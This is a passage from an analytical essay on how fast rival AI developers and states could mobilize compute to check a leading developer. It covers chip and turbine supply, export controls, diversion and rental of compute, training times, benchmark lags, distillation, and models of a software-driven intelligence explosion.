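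Lack of money is not the main reason for these delays. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on what a much larger expansion would require, calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could pay for everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years. But before expanding, a manufacturer also has to believe it will still have customers when the new plant opens. The leading turbine makers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and this time they have raised prices rather than greatly increasing production.

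Epoch AI infers from these waits that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and deploying it. It expected the growth of compute to slow as a result. So far, the record size of single data centers has kept doubling every seven months. That is weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecast concerned a developer's total compute and because the sites opening now use equipment ordered a year or more ago. If this rule holds, a follower that needs ten times its present compute would face a longer wait than one that needs to double it, even if it had plenty of money.

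A chip plant begun after the alarm would open too late for either window in the example. Followers would have to start building before the alarm, when they only suspect they will need the plant, or do without it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), RAND's study of how AI leads become permanent, recommends "prepositioned options" for much the same reason.

### Why followers cannot all jump the queue

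xAI got to the front of the queue largely by taking what was already available. In 2025 it accounted for 67 percent of the order book of its turbine supplier, by the count of Ontiveros and colleagues. That worked because one buyer wanted the turbines badly enough, and it left fewer for everyone else.

Suppose a factory makes 100 turbines a year and has orders for 200. A follower that needs ten and pays a high enough price can get them within weeks, and the other customers wait about five weeks longer. But if ten followers want 50 each, they need 500 turbines in total. That is five years of production even if every other customer gives up its place, because higher bids change the order of delivery without speeding up the factory.

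Colossus shows that one member of a coalition of rivals might mobilize in four months, but it doesn't prove that the whole coalition could. Similarly, the American government can use the Defense Production Act to put chosen customers first, but the customers behind them then wait longer, and the factory makes no more than before.

Changing who is supplied first could still help followers check the leader in two ways. If a follower outbids the leader for a batch of chips, it gains capacity that the leader loses. And since a single strong rival may be enough to restrain the leader, the followers could agree to let one of them go first. They would have to agree quickly and trust that follower not to become the next leader. The leader can also bid, and it may have more revenue and better terms with suppliers. If it expects a challenge, it has a reason to reserve turbines and chips before its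 rivals do, including some it does not need yet.

### What export controls change

American export controls limit which advanced chips companies may sell to China. A Chinese follower is therefore limited mainly by chips rather than electricity, and money does much less to fix a chip shortage than a power shortage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will produce 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026.

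Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory stacked beside the processor, and Huawei can't get enough of it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these ratios give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, enough to match Nvidia's, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing output.

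The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, similarly concludes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. These comparisons count only new chips, and a country also has the chips it bought earlier. Chinese developers can also train on domestic chips, though Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that this costs more and means using unreliable software.

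The United States could undo much of this delay by allowing chip exports. If it exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, the Council calculates, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China has the electricity to run that many chips, but it would have to build the sites. Colossus 1 used 139 megawatts for its first 100,000 H100 chips, which are closely related to the H200. At that rate, three million H200s would need about 4.2 gigawatts, or 19 times the IT power of the Ulanqab campus at the end of 2025.

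Export controls therefore give the leading state some control over how long its rivals need to mobilize. That state can lengthen the time for an adversary and shorten it for an ally, as the Biden administration tried to do with a rule that based countries' access to chips on their security ties with the United States. A British or German follower thus depends partly on Washington for access to American chips, even if it pays the same price as other buyers. The controls slightly help a second American company by removing some of the buyers it competes with for chips.

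The times below are for one buyer at current levels of demand, and they would lengthen if many followers tried the same route at once.

| Route | Time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Buy tens of thousands of chips for a site that already has power | About 6 months (Epoch AI) | Chip orders |
| Convert an existing building and use temporary power | 4 to 8 months to the first large cluster, as at Colossus 1 and 2 | Generators, permits and chips ordered in advance |
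| Build a 100-megawatt American site with its own power | 18 months to first operation (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | Turbines or engines |
| Build a 100-megawatt American site on the grid | 30 months to first operation (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | Grid connection |
| Build a 100-megawatt site in another country | 22 months in the UAE, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | Usually the grid |
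| Build a one-gigawatt site | 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing (Epoch AI) | Power equipment, transformers and chips |
| Build in China with domestic chips | 15 to 20 months to the first building at two campuses | Chip and memory production |
| Upgrade an existing chip plant | About 2 years (Epoch AI) | Chipmaking equipment |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip plant | 4 to 5 years (Epoch AI) | Permits, construction and equipment |

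## What followers can do with the compute they already have

A follower with enough chips of its own can skip construction. In the earlier example, that cut mobilization from 27 months to 15. Most big developers have a lot of chips, but these are already in use, many of them to serve customers. To get more chips quickly, a developer can divert them from its customers, rent them, or buy a company that has them.

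### Taking chips from customers

Developers use compute for research and development (R&D), including training new models, and for inference, or running finished models, mostly for customers. The more compute a follower uses for inference, the more it can move to R&D.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, in its share offering prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Paying customers accounted for at most $2.38 billion (27 percent), and free users for at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve customers, splitting its capacity roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the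 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Suppose a follower had the same finances as Anthropic and moved half of the compute that serves paying customers to research. This would shift $1.19 billion of compute over six months and raise its research compute by about 20 percent. If revenue fell in proportion, the follower would lose about $8.1 billion of the $16.29 billion that Anthropic earned in the period. It could take chips from free users first, which would raise research compute by up to 11 percent without losing any revenue immediately. But even if it stopped serving all paying and free users, its research compute would grow by only about half.

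A follower with OpenAI's even split between research and inference would gain more, since moving half of its inference compute would raise its research compute by 50 percent. It might also lose less revenue for each dollar of compute moved. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August of that year at $13 billion. On these rough figures, moving $4 billion of compute would have cost about $6.5 billion in annual revenue, or $1.60 for each dollar of compute. On Anthropic's 2026 accounts, the loss is nearly $7 for each dollar.

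At that price, a follower would do better to keep serving its customers and use the revenue to rent more chips, if any are available. Diverting chips from customers makes sense when there are none left to rent, or when a government covers the lost revenue. It also costs a developer less if it has few paying customers.

Developers do move chips between uses. In March 2025, a craze for AI-generated pictures brought ChatGPT a surge of new users, and OpenAI borrowed compute from its research division to serve them, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. A developer could presumably move chips from customers to research about as easily. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool for all purposes. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that the company could earn billions of dollars more by selling the compute its employees use, according to an interview summary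 in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. So Anthropic already gives up revenue for research, which leaves it less compute to move from customers to research in an emergency.

A developer may not be able to move all of its inference compute to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' models in their own data centers for their cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may not control those chips and so can't reassign them. Chips that serve customers may also be spread across many sites, which makes them poorly suited to one huge training run but still useful for other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that developers use most of their R&D compute before the final run begins, on experiments, artificial training data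 and models they never release.

Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have more computing power to shift to frontier AI because they also use AI chips in their older businesses. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. At the end of 2025, Google had about 4 million of these in operation, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used only about 1.6 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and its laboratory used about a million. Both companies could in principle more than double their frontier AI compute without building anything, but Google would have to drop cloud customers, and Meta would have to take chips from the systems that choose its posts and advertisements, which bring in most of its revenue.

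### Renting and buying

A developer with money can add rented compute quickly. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill almost tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. In the second quarter it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, which implies a bill of about $5.6 billion for that quarter and $3.4 billion for the one before. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion.

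Anthropic had arranged part of this capacity in advance, since it buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. But in the third quarter it also used $5 billion of compute from short-term deals, about half of the quarter's bill. These deals cost significantly more than multiyear contracts and were a main reason an operating profit of nearly $1 billion turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. With $17 billion in revenue that quarter, Anthropic could bear the extra expense of getting compute quickly.

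Anthropic rents some of its chips from a rival. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI built so quickly, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, around half of what xAI used at the end of 2025. By the time of the prospectus, the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

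So SpaceX, which owns xAI, could recover a large cluster in three months, and Anthropic would lose the same chips. Few followers can mobilize faster. But SpaceX would have to forgo $37 billion a year in rent and act before Anthropic found replacement chips. Other rivals have similar leverage over Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

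Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, advertising systems and AI for images, biology or robots. A follower that wants those chips has to outbid their current users. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. From the start of 2026 to May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose around 30 percent.

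The share of compute left for followers may also shrink. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A follower that planned to rent compute in an emergency would then have to rent from the small remainder or from the leaders themselves.

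A follower can also get chips by buying a company, but the best-known recent deals were for other things. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. A follower that bought OpenAI or Anthropic would get very little hardware, because both rent nearly all their compute. It would take over their leases, and the lessors might have a say in that. A cloud company owns chips, but its customers have contracts to use them, so a buyer might wait months or years before it could use the chips itself.

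### From chips to a working model

The length of a training run depends on its size and on how many chips work on it. The largest run with a known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If it manages 40 percent of that in practice, a run of this size needs about 14.5 million chip-days:

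5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 1.45 × 10⁷

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 145 days on 100,000 chips, 48 days on 300,000 (about the size of Colossus 1) and two weeks on a million. But the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a follower trying to match a leader's next model may need a much bigger run. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 16 months on 300,000 chips, or nearly five months on a million. A follower can therefore train a copy of last year's model much faster than it can match the one the leader is training now.

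After this main run, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its successes shape its later behaviour, and finally they test it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They assume that Claude Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, the related model for the general public.

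A follower could finish sooner, because those months include safety tests and some deliberate waiting. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and a much better version in May, so four months was enough for another round of training. A developer that wants the model only for its own researchers can start using it before the later stages are finished.

A follower that already has the chips might then need two to five months for the main run and one to four more for the later stages, or three to nine months in total. The six months for training in the earlier example fall within that range. This estimate assumes that the follower already knows what to train and that the first attempt works. Meta's experience shows that neither is certain.

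### Running many copies

A trained model does little to check a leader until the follower can run many copies of it. Once training ends, the follower can run them on the same chips, but any chip running copies is unavailable for training the next model.

Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models at once. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a long task by itself. A developer with 5 percent of that memory could run roughly 1.7 million to 8.6 million. Total capacity would reach into the billions with efficient open models, which anyone may download. If the work doesn't need the best model, a follower short of chips might therefore run many more copies of a smaller one.

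AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecasts that a leading company at the end of 2027 could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6 percent of its compute. This assumes large gains in the efficiency of algorithms and chips specialized for inference. A follower without those gains might run far fewer copies on the same number of chips.

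The age of the chips also matters. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips seem to have improved more at running agents than in H100-equivalents, so a follower with old chips is further behind than a count of H100-equivalents would show. China has a particular problem because running models takes a lot of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has very little.

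### How long catching up has taken

Many published estimates of the lag compare open models with closed ones, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run on servers they control. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of open models at four months (*Our latest work*), compared with an average of about three months in an analysis from October 2025. Chinese models, most of them open, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

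Lags in cyber operations look somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag of open models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed models in each of three eras. The era of reasoning models began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which the improved version of DeepSeek's R1 matched after eight and a half months. The next era, of models that work as agents, began in late 2025 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Open models took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the time as halving in each era, but the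 last drop was only 30 to 45 percent, and three eras are too few to say much about a fourth.

The choice of test can greatly change the estimated lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was only about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agent work and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty, the estimated lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

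The lead among American companies changes every few months. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, OpenAI looked unbeatable until Google's Gemini models overtook it in autumn 2025, and by spring 2026 businesses were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then closed much of the gap in coding. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro were at the frontier early in 2026, but scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed them in April.

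These changes are encouraging for the multipolar check, but they happened among companies that had already mobilized. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. Because both are always working on the next model, who leads in a given month can depend on the order of their releases. We can therefore infer little from these changes about a rival that starts only after it sees the leader pull away.

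### Meta's comeback

Meta comes closer to that case. Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, was an obvious disappointment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reorganized the company's AI work, made the Scale AI deal, put Wang in charge and offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Meta also moved chips towards frontier AI and signed large contracts to rent more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. The first model from the new effort, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

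Meta therefore took a year to get from a failed model to a competitive one, although it owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented and could easily pay for more. It still had to assemble a team and find out what to train. In the earlier example, noticing, deciding and training also add up to 12 months.

Meta has probably not caught up either. In August 2026, 16 months after Llama 4, it released more models, including Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop. They performed well for their price, but a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind in model performance and development (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*).

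xAI's Grok 4.6, released in the same week, scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index, a month after that model came out. xAI had done this with much less compute than OpenAI, going by the figures for the end of 2025. Google went the other way. It had more AI chips than any other company, but it lost top researchers, including its chief scientist, and had setbacks with Gemini. Compute clearly helps, but among companies that all have a lot of it, the order of their models doesn't follow the order of their chips.

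### Why calendar lag and catch-up time can differ

Most of these figures are calendar lags. Catching up can take more or less time than the lag, depending on how fast the follower moves compared with how fast the leader did. A follower that moves twice as fast, perhaps because it can see which methods worked, would make up a six-month lag in three months.

For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated both the calendar lag and the catch-up time. The calendar lag on Epoch AI's index was about five months. Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December 2026 on its own past trend, or in early March 2027 on the slower trend for Chinese models as a whole. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, the catch-up time is between five and eight months. The analysis gives 8.6 and 11 months because it counts from Mythos Preview's launch in April.

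Both figures depend on straight lines fitted to a few models' scores, and Mythos Preview's score is an estimate. By scaling01's calculation, Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14. If that continued, Moonshot could match each of Anthropic's older models in turn while falling further behind the newest one.

Cloutier and colleagues report catch-up times measured in retrospect, from the release of a particular model until a follower matched it. By this measure, followers have been able to reach a fixed target within six to nine months. In an emergency, the leader would probably keep advancing during that time.

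### What benchmark lags leave out

A benchmark score measures what one copy of a model can do, usually with little regard to its cost, but not how many copies the developer can run or how many people use them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese models are cheaper, so the gap in use is smaller than the gap in revenue, but probably still large. A follower that is five months behind on a benchmark index could therefore be years behind in deployment.

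Benchmark scores can also overstate how capable a follower's model is, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the public tests. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on the set of benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, which also take time to build.

The usual estimates of the lag are also based on release dates, so they leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. Suppose a Chinese model comes out five months after its American equivalent. If the American company held its model for three and a half months after training and the Chinese company held its own for one, the Chinese model was finished seven and a half months after the American one. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 was held even longer than Mythos. That is a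 fair defence of the trend they found, but it doesn't shorten the present lag.

Finally, nearly all of these lags come from a period when people did most of the research, but AI is now doing more of it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling in value about every month. Writing code is only part of research, and neither figure shows that progress has sped up by as much. But if AI greatly speeds up the leader's research, the lags of 2023 to 2026 will be a poor guide to how long followers need.

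### If the leader kept its best model private

Followers achieved these lags while the leaders were selling access to most of their best models. A rival could pay for an account, study the model's behavior and train its own model on the answers, a method developers call distillation. Distillation can also be indirect, with the leader's model grading the answers of the rival's model and the rival training on those grades.

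Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories and has tried to limit them. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. As weak evidence that the gain was large, scaling01 points out that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index between August and October 2025, even though American developers had more compute and better models to help them. The same analysis suggests that followers may also improve faster because they can see which direction works and aim at the popular public tests. The analysis covered only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may just have been lucky.

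If a leader stopped selling its best model, followers would lose the answers and grades it provides. They could still learn from publications, former employees and spies. They might also know roughly what the model can do, as they did when OpenAI announced its mathematics results, and knowing that something is possible makes it easier to decide what to try. Catching up would therefore slow but not stop. Nobody has a good measurement of how much followers gain from imitating the leader's outputs, but if we assume imitation supplies a third of a follower's speed, losing it would stretch a catch-up time of eight months to twelve.

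The restrictions on Mythos Preview offer a partial test of whether access to leading models matters. Only selected partners had access from April 2026, and three months later Kimi K3 was still well below Mythos Preview's estimated score. But in June Anthropic released Fable 5, which is nearly as capable on Epoch AI's index, so rivals went without a similar model for only two months. The longer lag on cyber tasks also fits the idea that access matters, since leaders restrict cyber abilities more than most other abilities. But followers could equally be lagging because they put less effort into cyber.

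Keeping a model private costs the leader money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026. A company with bills like that has to sell something, but it doesn't have to sell its best model. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview, and a company can earn a lot from a product like that while its researchers use the original. A government project might not need customers.

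Competition currently discourages a leader from holding back its best model. Business customers avoid long commitments so that they can switch to whichever model is best, and a leader that does this may lose them to a rival with a model almost as good as the one it withheld. This pressure weakens as the lead grows, because a company that is a year ahead can keep its newest model to itself and still sell the best model on the market. Followers would then lose access to the leader's best work when they were furthest behind.

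## How fast a leader's progress could accelerate through software

A leader that keeps its best model private can still use it for AI research. If that research produces a better model, which then does better research, the leader could speed up without buying more chips. How long followers have to respond depends heavily on the speed of this software-only feedback.

### Going round the loop

Each round starts with a trained model. The developer runs many copies of it as researchers on chips it already has. The copies look for more efficient training methods, better data and ways to get more out of a finished model, and they run experiments to test their ideas. The developer then uses the ideas that work to train a successor or improve the existing model. The resulting model may need less computing power, so more copies can run on the same chips, or it may be a better researcher. Either way,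 the next round starts with more research capacity.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

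This calculation assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, but it may need far more at first. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that an early system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. The copies also compete with experiments for chips.

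AI could speed up its own development through hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, compares the software loop with one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improving a finished one takes less. A better chip design has to go into production, and manufacturers then need many months to make enough chips. Building new factories takes years. Software research is also easier to automate because it is done entirely on computers and AI developers have plenty of data about their own work.

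The software loop is the fastest of the three feedback loops but also the most likely to stop accelerating. Once AI has fully automated the work, Forethought puts the chance that progress keeps accelerating at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip design alone and 80 percent for chip production alone. It calls these numbers very rough. They are compatible with a bumpy takeoff, in which software improves rapidly for a while, slows down, and speeds up again when better chips arrive.

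Followers would have more influence over the hardware loops than over software progress, because making better chips depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments could demand something in return for their help. A leader doesn't need those governments' permission to improve its software on chips it already owns.

### The basic equation

The simplest mathematical description of the feedback is:

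**dA/dt = kA^r**

Here A is the AI's capability, which many models measure by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. dA/dt is the rate at which A increases over time, t, and the constant k sets the pace. The exponent r determines how strongly gains in capability speed up further gains. If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, and A grows by the same amount each year.

Eth and Davidson explain the other cases with a toy example. Imagine that one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and that two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who write two papers a month. But the easiest discoveries are gone, so the next doubling needs more papers than the last. What happens depends on how many more:

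| Papers needed for successive doublings | Time each doubling takes | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | about 0.4 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2 and 2 months | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | about 1.4 | Progress accelerates |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which in the last row is eight months. The equation must stop being accurate before that time is up, at the latest when software approaches the physical limits of the chips.

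Followers may have little time even if r is below 1. If AI takes over research when software is doubling every month, and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months, even though progress is slowing. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to what a leading developer now gains in a year from better software and more hardware together.

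### Compute, duplicated effort and harder ideas

The value of r depends on several things that economists of innovation have studied for decades. Their version of the equation, as Forethought adapts it to AI, is:

**dA/dt = a(L^α C^(1−α))^λ A^(1−β)**

L is the amount of research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is a constant. The other symbols describe how research works:

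- **α** is the weight of labour relative to compute. At 0.5 they matter equally.
- **λ** accounts for duplicated effort. When it is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the discoveries, because researchers repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
- **β** measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. L then grows in proportion to A, while C stays the same. The long equation reduces to the basic one, with r = 1 + αλ − β. The additional labour adds αλ to r, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. Progress accelerates if αλ is larger than β.

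Forethought's central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.05. Because r is barely above 1, each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the last.

Researchers often report the ratio αλ/β instead, which they call "returns to research effort" and, confusingly, also write as r. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but it does not show how quickly progress accelerates, because that depends on the difference between αλ and β.

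Chan and colleagues get a much more abrupt acceleration from a similar ratio. They use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, whose central values for the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9. Leaving out the effect of compute, they set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, AI would become infinitely capable at about 19 months, so the equation must stop holding soon after the 17-month mark.

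Their value for λ means that extra researchers make each other more productive, whereas Forethought assumes they make each other less productive. The data can't settle this. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval for the ratio extends well below 1, where progress would slow down.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also simulates the software loop many times with different assumptions. The simulations start when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the company gets no additional compute, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice.

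The results are in years of progress at the recent pace, counting both better software and more compute. Software accounts for half of that progress by assumption, so it has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one year alone, without more compute.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into 1 year or less | Chance that it fits into 4 months or less |
|---|---|---|
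| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities apply only if AI fully automates AI research, and they don't tell us how likely that is. They also depend on four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Range | Median | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Researchers' guesses and a simple economic model |
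| Returns to research effort (αλ/β) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | A measurement with large adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software hits its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years | Mostly judgment |
| Benefit of more parallel labour (αλ) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Judgment |

Of the quantities used to estimate how fast software could improve, the returns to research effort come closest to having been measured. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Forethought raised this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and then to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then lowered the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have larger machines to find new methods for, and to 1.2 because later ideas are harder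 to find. Progress accelerates only if the figure is above 1. The final estimate is above 1 by only 0.2, which is much less than any of the adjustments, so the measurement alone doesn't show that progress would accelerate.

There is even less evidence for the size of the initial speed-up. Five surveyed researchers thought that such an AI workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which corresponds to 10 times faster for software. When they estimated the sources of speed-up separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. The economic model gives 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI may already have found the easiest improvements.

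Forethought estimates the room for improvement by comparing AI with the human brain. It guesses that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. It then guesses how much better an ideal learner could be than a brain. People, for example, live too briefly to take in much data, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects and often learn from poorly presented material. Forethought says it is especially uncertain about this input.

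The one-year figures depend mainly on the guesses about the initial speed-up. If that speed-up just continues, without the feedback, three years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60 percent chance under Forethought's assumed range. Ten years of progress requires at least 20, which has a chance of about 17 percent. The full simulation, which includes the feedback, gives almost exactly the same results.

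The four-month figures do depend on the feedback. Without it, three years of progress in four months would require an 18-fold speed-up. The chance of that is only about 20 percent, half the chance in the simulation.

Forethought also simulated a gradual rise in automation, starting from today's AI. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rose to 32 percent, presumably because this version starts with more room for improvement and higher returns. In reality, a leader would probably also keep adding compute, which would speed up progress further.

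### How generation time limits the acceleration

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery made the AI better at once. In reality, a developer has to train, test and install a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one such round the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the finite improvement in each round.

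For example, suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build. If the first takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and infinitely many generations fit into one year. But if training and testing never take less than six weeks, the developer completes only four generations in that year, and its AI becomes 16 times as capable. In the following year it completes eight more, for another 256-fold improvement.

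A minimum generation time rules out the vertical curve but still allows very fast growth. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over research from people and the rounds get shorter, then continue at a steady, very fast exponential rate, and finally level off. He warns that even if AI research ran ten times as fast without accelerating further, it would create many of the same dangers.

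Nobody knows how short the rounds could become. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Training runs could also get shorter. Eth and Davidson imagine that software becomes 30 times as efficient when training takes two months. The developer could then train in a third of that time and still have a tenfold efficiency gain to use on a better model.

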